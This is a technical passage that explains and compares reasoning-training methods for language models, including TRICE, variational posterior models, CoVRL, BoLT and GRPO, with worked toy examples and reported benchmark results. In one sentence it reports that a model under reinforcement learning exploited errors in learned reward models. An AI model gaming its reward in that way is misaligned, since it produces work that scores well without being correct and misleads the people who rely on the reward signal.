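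Phan and colleagues expect the bias to be small when the pass rate is high or the parameters change slowly, so it should shrink during training if accuracy rises and the learning rate falls. They lowered the learning rate tenfold on BIG-Bench Hard but kept it constant on GSM8K, where the method relied mostly on rising accuracy to reduce the bias. They did not measure the bias in their experiments.

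TRICE leaves a question out of the gradient until it has a correct trace for that question in memory. Phan and colleagues justify this by noting that a wrong trace has zero likelihood and cannot represent the posterior. That is true, but the log-likelihood objective gives the most weight to the questions that TRICE leaves out.

### Learning from incorrect attempts

So far, a failed attempt has served only to keep the old trace in place. TRICE can also use it to make the gradient less noisy. Write $s(z)$ for the score of a trace. Since the average score of the model's own samples is zero, one can subtract a multiple of the new attempt's score without changing the expected gradient:

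$$\hat g = s(z') - \beta\, s(\tilde z),$$

where $z'$ is the trace in memory after the update. The subtracted term is a control variate, a zero-mean quantity that reduces variance if it is correlated with the estimate. Reward baselines in reinforcement learning rely on the same fact about scores. There are two cases:

$$\hat g = \begin{cases} (1-\beta)\, s(\tilde z) & \text{if the new attempt is correct,}\\ s(z) - \beta\, s(\tilde z) & \text{if it is incorrect.}\end{cases}$$

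A correct attempt gets weight $1-\beta$. If the attempt is incorrect, it gets weight $-\beta$, which makes it less likely, and the stored trace gets full weight. Phan and colleagues set $\beta$ to roughly the pass rate, so a model that is usually right learns little from each success and much from each failure.

In the toy question, with a posterior sample in memory and $\beta = 0.5$, the estimates are as follows.

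| Stored trace | New attempt | Probability | Estimate without control variate | Estimate with control variate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| A or B | B | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2 |
| A | C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 |
| B | C | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2 |

Both columns average to 0.4, the true gradient. The variance falls only a little, from 0.16 to 0.14.

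The benefit is much larger for an accurate model. For one parameter, let $v$ be the variance of the score over all attempts and $v_+$ its variance over correct ones. The variance of the estimate is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = (1 - 2\beta p)\,v_+ + \beta^2 v.$$

As $p$ approaches 1, nearly every attempt is correct, so $v$ approaches $v_+$. With $\beta = p$, the expression approaches $(1 - 2 + 1)\,v_+ = 0$. If the toy question keeps its four-to-one ratio of A to B while the pass rate rises, the variance without the control variate stays at 0.16. With the control variate, the variance is 0.036 at a pass rate of 0.95 and 0.008 at 0.99.

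A model that always answers a question correctly has nothing left to learn from it. The basic estimator still pushes the model towards whichever correct trace it sampled. The control variate scales that push by $1-\beta$, which is close to zero in this case. The rare failures still cause large updates.

At a pass rate of 0.1, the control variate barely helps, lowering the variance in the toy example from 0.16 to 0.158. It can even increase the variance, because each question's pass rate is unknown in practice and $\beta$ has to be estimated. TRICE estimates it from the share of successful attempts at the *other* questions in the batch. This keeps $\beta$ independent of the attempt it multiplies, but makes it too high for a difficult question among easy ones. With $p = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the toy variance rises to 0.191. Phan and colleagues also tried a running estimate for each question,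 but found no measurable advantage. The control variate also does not reduce the bias from outdated traces.

### Why STaR underweights difficult questions

Zelikman and colleagues derived STaR as an approximate policy gradient on the pass rate $p$. Phan and colleagues point out that

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p\,\nabla_\theta \log p,$$

so this objective multiplies each question's log-likelihood gradient by its pass rate. A question with a pass rate of 1% counts 90 times less than one with a pass rate of 90%, and the model may give up on questions that it cannot yet solve.

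The memory removes this factor. Without the memory, a question would contribute only when the new attempt succeeds, which happens with probability $p$, so its average contribution would be $\nabla_\theta\, p$. With a correct trace in memory, the question contributes every time it comes up, and its average contribution is $\nabla_\theta \log p$, apart from the bias described above.

The argument fits STaR's derivation better than the loop used in practice. The loop trains on one trace per solved question, so a question the model barely solves counts as much as an easy one, and hard questions are underweighted only when they go unsolved and drop out. At the end of training on GSM8K, TRICE with the control variate lacked a correct trace for 1.2% of the questions, compared with almost 20% for STaR.

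### The experiments

The STaR results on PaLM 2-M described earlier come from the same 2023 experiments that tested TRICE. The GSM8K runs used the base model because the instruction-tuned version's training data included GSM8K. The BIG-Bench Hard runs used the instruction-tuned version. Each BIG-Bench Hard task had its own training run, with 60% of the questions for training and the rest for testing. Rejection sampling made four attempts per question on a quarter as many questions per step, which kept the amount of computation equal.

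The table gives test accuracy in percent with greedy decoding. Except where noted, the BIG-Bench Hard runs started from worked examples that the model itself had written.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard, average of 27 tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Training on answers alone, no traces | 70.4 | 19.4 |
| Training on human-written solutions | – | 58.6 |
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6 | 77.9 |
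| TRICE without control variate | 67.8 | 72.8 |
| TRICE with control variate | 72.8 | 74.7 |
| TRICE with control variate, other starting examples | 76.7 (human-written) | 77.7 (not model-written) |

On BIG-Bench Hard, TRICE clearly beat the other methods that learn from self-written traces. On GSM8K it did not beat rejection sampling, although Phan and colleagues write in their discussion that TRICE outperforms it on both benchmarks. When they took the most common answer among 40 samples instead, rejection sampling was again ahead on GSM8K, with 87.0% against 86.6% for the best TRICE run. TRICE reached high accuracy on the GSM8K training questions much faster, but it was not more accurate than rejection sampling on new questions.

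The control variate added 1.9 points on GSM8K and 5 points on BIG-Bench Hard. More than a third of the BIG-Bench Hard gain came from one task, a logic puzzle about who is lying, where accuracy rose from 51% to 99%. The starting examples mattered at least as much on some tasks, because even a correct acceptance rule helps little if the model almost never writes a correct trace to accept. In multistep arithmetic, TRICE scored 2% when it started from the model's own examples and 59% when it started from human-written ones.

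These numbers say little about how TRICE would perform on a current model with all its weights in training.

### Later use

Later methods have used parts of TRICE more often than the whole algorithm. *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2025) cites TRICE and uses the same posterior-average gradient. Its hidden variable is a written principle for improving a first draft, together with the improved draft. Both are sampled by hinted rejection sampling, without a Markov chain.

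The estimator in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* uses almost the same control variate. It makes $N$ fresh attempts at a question, averages the scores of the $K$ correct ones and subtracts the average score of all $N$. Each correct attempt then has weight $(1 - K/N)/K$ and each incorrect one $-(K/N)/K$, so the observed pass rate $K/N$ takes the place of $\beta$. Because this $\beta$ is computed separately for each question, it avoids the problem of difficult questions in easy batches. The estimator stores no earlier attempts, so a question with no success in $N$ attempts contributes nothing to that step.

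Large groups of attempts make a memory less necessary. With 16 attempts, a question with a pass rate of 10% has an 81% chance of at least one success. At a pass rate of 1%, the chance is only 15%, so a stored trace is still useful. Reinforcement learning has a similar technique called experience replay. *RLEP* (2025) collects correct traces from an earlier training run and mixes some of them with fresh attempts at the same question. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) stores one example of each distinct kind of correct solution when it first appears and never replaces it. This lets the model keep training on rare solutions, which TRICE would soon overwrite with common ones because its memory is meant to follow the posterior.

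*Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) also applies Metropolis-Hastings sampling to traces, but outside training, when a model answers a question with no known answer to check against. Its target is a sharpened version of the model's own distribution, which favours traces that already have high probability under the model. Each proposal rewrites the current trace from a chosen decision point onward, whereas TRICE writes every new trace from the beginning. On the 7B model Qwen2.5, this method was more accurate than ordinary sampling on mathematics, programming and science questions.

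## What does a model trained to infer the reasoning from the answer add?

Rejection sampling and TRICE rely on the model reaching the right answer without seeing it, even though the training data already contains that answer. An alternative is to train a second model, $q_\phi(z \mid x,y)$, which takes the question and the answer and generates a trace that connects them. If $q_\phi$ approximates the posterior well, one sample from it replaces a long search. This is amortized inference. Training $q_\phi$ takes a lot of compute, but afterwards each question needs only a few samples.

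### The evidence lower bound

Multiplying and dividing each term of the marginal likelihood by $q$ turns the sum into an average over traces from $q$. Jensen's inequality then gives

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \log \sum_z q_\phi(z \mid x,y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,c(z,y)}{q_\phi(z \mid x,y)} \;\ge\; \sum_z q_\phi(z \mid x,y)\,\log \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,c(z,y)}{q_\phi(z \mid x,y)}.$$

The right-hand side is the ELBO, $\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi)$. It has two parts:

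$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi) = \sum_z q_\phi(z \mid x,y) \log c(z,y) - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_\phi(z \mid x,y)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(z \mid x)\bigr).$$

The first part is higher when the traces from $q$ lead to the answer. The second penalizes traces that the model would rarely write unaided. With a yes-or-no check, a single wrong trace makes the first part minus infinity, so practical methods usually replace $c(z,y)$ with the probability of the answer given the trace.

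By Bayes' rule, $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,c(z,y)$ equals the marginal likelihood times the posterior. Substituting this into the ELBO shows how loose the bound is:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_\phi(z \mid x,y)\,\|\,p_\theta(z \mid x,y)\bigr).$$

The gap is the reverse KL divergence from $q$ to the true posterior. In the toy question, suppose $q$ writes traces A and B equally often, while the posterior assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The gap is $0.5 \log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 \log(0.5/0.2) \approx 0.223$, so the bound guarantees a pass rate of only 0.4 when the true value is 0.5.

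Updating $\phi$ to raise the ELBO is an approximate E-step, which moves $q$ towards the posterior. Updating $\theta$ is the M-step, which trains the model on traces from $q$. As with hinted prompts, the M-step can raise a loose bound without raising the pass rate.

### More traces give a tighter bound

The ratio inside the ELBO, $\rho(z) = \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,c(z,y)/q_\phi(z \mid x,y)$, averages to the pass rate as long as $q$ can write every correct trace. Averaging several ratios before taking the logarithm therefore gives a better bound:

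$$\mathcal{L}_K = \mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_K \sim q}\left[\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho(z_k)\right] \le \mathcal{L}_{K+1} \le \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient with respect to $\theta$ weights the score of each trace by its share of the total ratio, $\rho(z_k)/\sum_j \rho(z_j)$. With one trace, this weight is always 1, so the model imitates whatever trace $q$ produces. With more traces, the weights correct some of the errors in $q$. In the toy example, the ratios are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so a sample with one A and one B gets exactly the posterior weights.

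| Traces per question | Pass rate guaranteed by the bound | Average training weight on A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.447 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.475 | 0.74 |
| Limit of many traces | 0.500 | 0.80 |

If $q$ were the exact posterior, both ratios would be 0.5 and a single trace would be enough. But if $q$ never generates B, the guaranteed pass rate stays at 0.4 no matter how many traces are sampled. A good $q$ must cover all the ways of reaching the answer, and whether it does depends on how it is trained.

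### Training by matching probabilities to rewards

In 2023, Hu and colleagues trained $q$ with an objective from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a family of methods that learn to sample objects with probability proportional to a reward. The reward for a trace is the joint probability of the trace and the answer under the original model. This probability is proportional to the posterior probability of the trace given the answer.

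The training loss compares different places at which the same trace could stop. Let $Q_i$ be the probability that $q$ writes the first $i$ tokens and then stops, and $R_i$ the reward for those tokens. If $q$ samples in proportion to the reward, then $Q_i/Q_j = R_i/R_j$ for every pair of stopping points. The loss is the squared violation of this condition,

$$\sum_{i<j} \left(\log \frac{R_i\,Q_j}{R_j\,Q_i}\right)^2.$$

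The intractable marginal likelihood cancels in the ratio $R_i/R_j$. The loss is also zero on every trace when $q$ is right, so the training traces can come from any source that can produce every possible trace. Hu and colleagues combined fresh samples, samples drawn at a different temperature and stored samples from earlier.

A small experiment shows how this differs from maximizing reward. GPT-J had to generate a random integer between 0 and 100. Training with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, taught the model to write valid numbers, but some were still far more common than others. Once every output is valid, all rewards are equal, so the expected policy gradient is zero. With GFlowNet training, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

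For classification and arithmetic, Hu and colleagues gave the sampler $q$ only the question, so after training it could reason about new questions. With ten labelled examples, it beat supervised fine-tuning by 10.9 percentage points at telling subjective from objective sentences. On integer arithmetic with 50 demonstrations, they report a 63% advantage over both supervised fine-tuning and PPO. These are small tasks with short traces. The loss requires rewards at many stopping points, which take a lot of compute to calculate when a trace runs to thousands of tokens.

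Sun, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning*, apply amortized inference to models that read images as well as text. They use a sparse reward to give token-level learning signals, which presumably avoids some of this computation. When the model answers a question, they rank candidate answers by marginal likelihood instead of using search methods that need more computation. They report gains over leading vision-language models on four reasoning benchmarks.

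### How the answer leaks into the trace

Raising the ELBO with respect to $\phi$ is the most direct way to train $q$, but it worked badly in pilot experiments for *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*. $q$ tended to take shortcuts, such as copying the answer into the trace.

The reverse KL helps explain this, because it is an average over only the traces that $q$ writes. For example, the trace "The answer is 180" contains no reasoning, but the unaided model would occasionally write such a trace and be right, so the posterior gives it some probability, say $e^{-10}$ (about one in 22,000). If $q$ always writes this trace, its reverse KL is 10. If $q$ instead writes natural traces of 2,000 tokens, and its log probability for them exceeds the posterior's by an average of just 0.01 per token, its reverse KL is 20. The shortcut has the lower reverse KL, although the model learns nothing from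 it about solving the problem.

The same shortcut makes the forward KL infinite, because $q$ assigns zero probability to the other traces in the posterior. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* therefore trains $q$ with the forward KL.

1. The reasoning model writes several traces from the question alone.
2. It samples several answers after each trace, and the share of correct answers becomes the weight of that trace.
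3. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1 for each question, one trains $q$ to reproduce the traces when it sees both the question and the answer.

The model writes these traces without the answer in its prompt, so it cannot copy it. But $q$ again depends on the model solving questions unaided. With a yes-or-no check, $q$ is trained on the same data as in rejection sampling, with the answer added to the prompt. A trained $q$ therefore helps with unsolved questions only if what it learns from the solved ones generalizes to them.

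### The problem with long likelihood ratios

Weighting the traces from $q$ also requires the ratio $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)/q_\phi(z \mid x,y)$, which is a product over all tokens. If each token of a 2,000-token trace is 1% less likely under the model than under $q$, the ratio is $0.99^{2000}$, or about two in a billion. A second trace of the same length whose tokens are each 0.5% less likely would get about 24,000 times as much weight. One of the sampled traces would therefore usually receive nearly all the weight.

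*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* replaces the ratio with its geometric mean per token,

$$\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)}{q_\phi(z \mid x,y)}\right)^{1/|z|},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of tokens. The two traces now have ratios of 0.99 and 0.995, so their weights depend almost entirely on how often they lead to correct answers. This is much less noisy, but it introduces a bias. The weights no longer approach the posterior as the number of traces grows, and the lower bound no longer justifies the update exactly.

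The bias also weakens the protection against leaks. Suppose a 2,000-token hinted trace jumps to the right substitution in one token, which $q$ writes with near certainty but the unaided model writes with probability 0.0001. The full ratio would cut the trace's weight by a factor of 10,000, while the geometric mean cuts it by half a percent. Most of the protection must then come from how $q$ was trained.

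### Results with a separate posterior model

The main experiments used Bespoke-Stratos-17k, a set of 16,710 mathematics and programming problems, each with a long trace generated by one of two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B-Preview. Two copies of the same base model were trained separately on this dataset, one as the initial reasoning model and the other as $q$. Then $q$ generated eight traces for each problem, and the final model was trained on the highest-weighted of the eight and the stronger model's original trace.

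The table gives average accuracy in percent for the Qwen3 base models. The mathematics column averages five tests, and the other column averages five tests of programming, science and general knowledge.

| Model and training data | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 21.4 | 18.3 |
| 4B, stronger models' traces | 51.4 | 40.4 |
| 4B, same plus traces from $q$ | 55.7 | 46.1 |
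| 4B, same plus traces written without the hint | 48.2 | 37.8 |
| 8B, before training | 33.3 | 27.5 |
| 8B, stronger models' traces | 58.5 | 49.5 |
| 8B, same plus traces from $q$ | 62.8 | 54.7 |

Most of the improvement over the base models comes from imitating stronger models, and the traces from $q$ add 4 to 6 points. The hint matters, since traces written without it made the 4B model worse than adding no traces. However, the comparison does not separate the effect of training $q$ from the effect of showing a model the answer in a prompt.

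The hint also contains more than the final answer. In the paper's printed example, a multiple-choice question about parallelograms, the hint is a complete worked solution that defines each term and examines all five options. The model $q$ then has to expand a finished solution into a long train of thought, which is much easier than finding a derivation from the answer alone. These results therefore provide little evidence about the original problem, in which the data contains only questions and answers.

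A smaller experiment, with 1,000 problems and the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model, offers better evidence that $q$ carries over to new questions. The final model trained on all eight weighted traces, without the stronger models' originals, and averaged 45.4% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 40.4% for training on the originals. When $q$ had learned from about 16,000 other problems and none of these 1,000, the average was 45.7%. Raising the number of traces per question from 1 towards 32 tended to improve the final model, as the multi-sample bound would suggest.

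A reverse-KL method can work despite leakage. Reinforcement Learning Teachers also trains a model to explain known solutions. It rewards an explanation for making the solution likely and for being likely under a student model that isn't given the answer. This reward closely resembles the reverse-KL objective. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method reached 47.6% in mathematics, while four versions of the forward-KL method reached 47.9% to 49.0%.

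The separate $q$ takes a lot of compute. It needed an extra round of fine-tuning and, for the full dataset, about 134,000 sampled traces. The reasoning model then wrote eight answers for each trace to estimate the trace's accuracy, over a million answers in total. The experiments stopped after $q$ and the reasoning model had each trained once, so they do not show whether alternating between the two would keep helping.

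### Hinted training, unhinted use

At test time the model does not see the answer, so it must write its traces from the question alone. Training on traces from $q$ would cause no difficulty if $q$ were the exact posterior, because those traces would be the model's own correct traces. In practice $q$ is approximate and can write steps that make sense only to someone who already knows the answer. A model that imitates these steps may learn to guess in places where it should search.

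To reduce this mismatch, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, train hinted and unhinted writing together. They use one network with two prompts. One asks for reasoning and then an answer, and the other puts the answer first and asks for the reasoning afterwards. The method, CoVRL, averages the two resulting distributions at every token:

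$$m(z_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q_\theta(z_t \mid x, y, z_{<t}).$$

Replacing $q$ with $m$ in the ELBO gives the training objective. The reward for a trace is the log probability of the reference answer given that trace, so training doesn't require a verifier. A KL penalty keeps $m$ close to what the model writes unaided.

Sampling from $m$ would require running both prompts for every new token. CoVRL instead picks one of the prompts at random for each trace and corrects for the difference afterwards by weighting each token. Suppose a token has probability 0.1 under the unhinted prompt and 0.5 under the hinted one, and therefore 0.3 under the mixture. Its weight is 0.3/0.1 = 3 if the trace came from the unhinted prompt, and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 if it came from the hinted one. Since $m$ includes both distributions, training on a good hinted trace also directly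 raises the probability of writing the same tokens without the hint.

The drawback of the mixture is a looser bound, because the mixture can match the posterior only if the unhinted distribution does too. That would mean the model already reasons correctly every time.

Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on non-mathematical questions from the web. Its average accuracy on nine tests, six of them mathematical, rose from 37.8% to 50.2%. They also trained the model with five other methods that need no verifier, using the same data and settings. The best of these reached 47.9%. RAVR, which samples only hinted traces, reached 47.8%, and JEPO, which samples only unhinted ones, reached 46.5%. They did not compare their method's accuracy with that of reinforcement learning that uses a verifier.

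An even split between traces from the hinted and unhinted prompts worked best, and taking 90% from the hinted prompt worked better than taking 90% from the unhinted one. When unhinted traces dominated, they grew shorter during training. Wen and colleagues suggest that rewards were hard to improve, so the model reduced the KL penalty instead.

The mismatch can reduce accuracy. When Wen and colleagues cut the weight of the KL penalty to 0.1, the two distributions diverged and average accuracy fell to 27.4%, about ten percentage points below the untrained model.

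Sharing one network keeps the added training time low. A training step took 36.1 seconds, compared with 30.3 for GRPO, and the difference is small because both methods spend most of their time writing the traces. The gains are smaller for models that have already learned to reason. Accuracy rose from 55.9% to 59.9% for the Qwen3-8B reasoning model and from 61.6% to 62.5% for the 14B version, with losses on several individual tests.

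### Inferring the thoughts behind ordinary text

The same mathematics applies to ordinary text without questions, where $x$ is the preceding passage, $y$ is the next passage, and $z$ is the unwritten reasoning between them. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to get more out of a limited supply of pretraining text. Its algorithm, Bootstrapping Latent Thoughts (BoLT), is a form of Monte Carlo EM, in which random samples approximate the E-step.

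A single model again does both tasks. In half of the training examples, the thought comes before the passage, so the model learns to think and then write. In the other half, the thought comes after, so the model learns to infer it from the text. Each round then has two steps.

1. In the E-step, the model reads a passage and samples four candidate thoughts. Each gets the weight $\rho$ from the multi-sample bound, and the algorithm picks one at random in proportion to these weights.
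2. In the M-step, a model trains on the text with the chosen thoughts by ordinary next-token prediction.

The weights discourage leaks here too. A thought that repeats the coming passage predicts it perfectly, but is about as improbable as the passage itself. A short thought that makes the passage much more likely gets a higher weight, unless $q$ assigns it such a high probability that the denominator cancels the advantage.

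The experiments continued the pretraining of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on mathematical web pages. In a first test, the larger model GPT-4o-mini wrote the thoughts, and TinyLlama trained on them together with 480 million tokens of text. It then solved 25.4% of MATH problems, compared with 5.7% after repeated training on the same text without thoughts, 11.2% after the same amount of training on entirely new text, and 19.4% after training on paraphrases of the text that included the reasoning.

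In the bootstrapping test, GPT-4o-mini wrote the initial thoughts, for only 240 million tokens. TinyLlama then wrote its own thoughts for a fixed set of 1.92 billion tokens, and each round restarted training from the base model. MATH accuracy rose through the third round, and the lower bound on likelihood rose through the fourth. The models also outperformed models trained on the raw text with the same amount of computation. When the first round was tested with one, two, four and eight candidate thoughts, more candidates gave better models.

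Ruan and colleagues' experiment shows that inference and training can improve each other over repeated rounds, whereas *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* ran only one. The experiment was small, covered one subject and began with help from a stronger model. Accuracy on GSM8K word problems, measured with worked examples in the prompt, fell over successive rounds, though it stayed above that of a model trained on raw text. The decline disappeared after fine-tuning on the task. The researchers suspect that training on so much mathematical text weakened the model's grasp of everyday language.

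Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Memory Palace*, used the same lower bound, the ELBO, to train robots from demonstrations. The known answer is the demonstrator's action, and the hidden variable is a sequence of learned tokens with no meaning in ordinary language. On a real peg-insertion task, their policy succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with 30% for a standard diffusion policy. As in the language experiments, the ELBO alone was not enough, and they had to add techniques to keep the hidden sequence from collapsing.

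## How does outcome-reward reinforcement learning train the same model?

In outcome-reward reinforcement learning, the model generates a group of $G$ traces for a question, and a verifier gives each trace a reward $r_i$ of 0 or 1. The update multiplies the score of each trace, $s(z_i) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid x)$, by a weight. This requires neither a second model nor the likelihood of the answer. The main algorithms differ mostly in how they choose the weight.

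### REINFORCE and the leave-one-out baseline

With a 0-1 reward, the expected reward is the pass rate $p$, and the score-function identity gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, c(z,y)\, s(z) \approx \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i\, s(z_i).$$

The estimate on the right is REINFORCE, which gives correct traces a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0. It is unbiased but noisy, even on questions the model always answers correctly, as is TRICE without the control variate.

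A baseline reduces this noise, and the other attempts at the same question supply a good one. The leave-one-out method (RLOO) subtracts their average reward:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

This baseline leaves the estimate unbiased because the other attempts are independent of $z_i$. Subtracting the mean of all $G$ rewards would include each attempt's own reward in its baseline, which would multiply the average gradient by $(G-1)/G$. This factor is the same for every question, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

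In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models need anything more elaborate than a basic policy gradient. The usual choice was PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward from a partial response. The basic policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. They suggest that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so the gradients are much less noisy than for an agent that starts from random behavior. The rewards came from a learned model of human preferences, so the result may not carry over fully to long reasoning traces.

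### GRPO and a group of eight attempts

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to avoid the cost of the value model, which is typically about as large as the model being trained. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in a trace gets the same weight, called its advantage. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The table lists the weights before averaging over the eight attempts.

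| Method | Each of 2 correct traces | Each of 6 wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 0 |
| Rejection sampling (average over correct traces) | 4 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.857 | −0.286 |
| Mean subtracted, no division | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | 1.732 | −0.577 |

In each of the last three rows, the weight on a correct trace is three times as large as the weight on a wrong one and has the opposite sign, so for a single group these methods differ only in step size.

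The difference matters when training combines many questions. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies a question's update by about $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard questions gain influence. The average update also no longer follows the pass rate itself. But a group with one success in eight still has less total influence than a group with four. With the division, the absolute weights add up to 5.3 for the first group and 8 for the second. Without it, they add up to 1.75 and 4.

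Liu and colleagues identified a second bias, which arises because GRPO as first published divides each trace's update by its number of tokens. A wrong trace of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong trace of 100 tokens gets, which favors long wrong answers over short ones. This bias may explain part of the growth in trace length during training, which researchers had often read as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues' variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also leaves out the standard deviation and describes this as recent practice.

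If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every weight in the last three rows is zero (GRPO adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero). *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) examines training that excludes such groups. At a true pass rate of 10%, the remaining groups of eight have an average success rate of 17.6%, so their means are misleading as baselines. With plain mean subtraction, excluding groups leaves the average direction of a question's update unchanged, because the excluded groups would have contributed nothing. Replacing them with other groups does change how much the question counts.

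### Clipping when samples are reused

The score-function identity applies to traces generated by the current model. Generating traces is slow, so training often makes several updates from one large batch. To train DeepSeek-R1, for example, DeepSeek generated 8,192 traces at a time and split them into 16 smaller batches, so the model had already been updated 15 times when it reached the last one.

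PPO and GRPO correct for this with the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$ between a token's probability now and its probability when it was sampled. They then limit the correction by maximizing

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a correct trace stops receiving updates once its probability rises by 20%, and a token in a wrong trace stops once its probability falls by 20%. A token whose probability has moved in the opposite direction still receives updates. The upper limit restricts rare tokens most. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 on one batch, while a token at 0.9 cannot reach its limit of 1.08. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit. *APPO* (2026) describes this as one of DAPO's measures against a loss of randomness in the model's output.

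Clipping matters more when samples are reused for more updates. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update after each round of sampling, so every ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect. Ahmadian and colleagues found clipping active less than 5% of the time and could remove it without harm. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) calls the clip ratio crucial, because a low value removes the gradient for many tokens and a high one can make training unstable. Its first reinforcement-learning stage used $\varepsilon = 10$. Since a ratio cannot be negative, this setting limits only increases beyond a factor of 11 and never limits how far the probability of a wrong trace can fall.

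### DeepSeek-R1 and current practice

*DeepSeek-R1* made this approach standard. It trained its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from a pretrained base model using only GRPO, with 16 traces per question and rule-based rewards for correct answers and the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because the model being trained tended to exploit their errors in large-scale training. Liu and colleagues found that the base model already paused to check its work before reinforcement learning, so not all of the resulting behavior was new.

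The released model, DeepSeek-R1, combined both kinds of training. It was fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, then went through reinforcement learning, rejection sampling with further fine-tuning, and a second stage of reinforcement learning. In December 2025, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues described reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the dominant way to improve reasoning in *A Comedy of Estimators*.

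GRPO is still in use. According to the model card for DeepSeek's 2026 V4 series, the company first trains separate experts for different domains with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then merges them by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own text and learns from the probabilities that a teacher assigns to that text. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan et al., 2026) shows that on-policy distillation minimizes the reverse KL from student to teacher. Developers of closed models may use other training methods.

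### The best model under a KL penalty

Many versions add a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model at the start of training. For one question, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_z \pi(z)\,r(z) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, define

$$\pi^*(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}.$$

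Then $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) = \beta \log \pi^*(z) - r(z) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into $J$ cancels the reward and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best model is therefore the reference model with each trace reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

In the toy question, let $e^{1/\beta} = 9$, so $\beta \approx 0.455$. Traces A, B and C get weights of $0.4 \times 9 = 3.6$, $0.1 \times 9 = 0.9$ and 0.5. Dividing by their sum of 5 gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10. The pass rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and A remains four times as likely as B.

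As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight on correct traces grows without limit and the probabilities approach 0.8, 0.2 and 0. This is the reference model's posterior given a correct answer, which is also the target of the E-step. When $\beta$ is exactly zero, however, a model that always writes A also gets the full reward, so the objective no longer favors this distribution or preserves the variety of correct traces.

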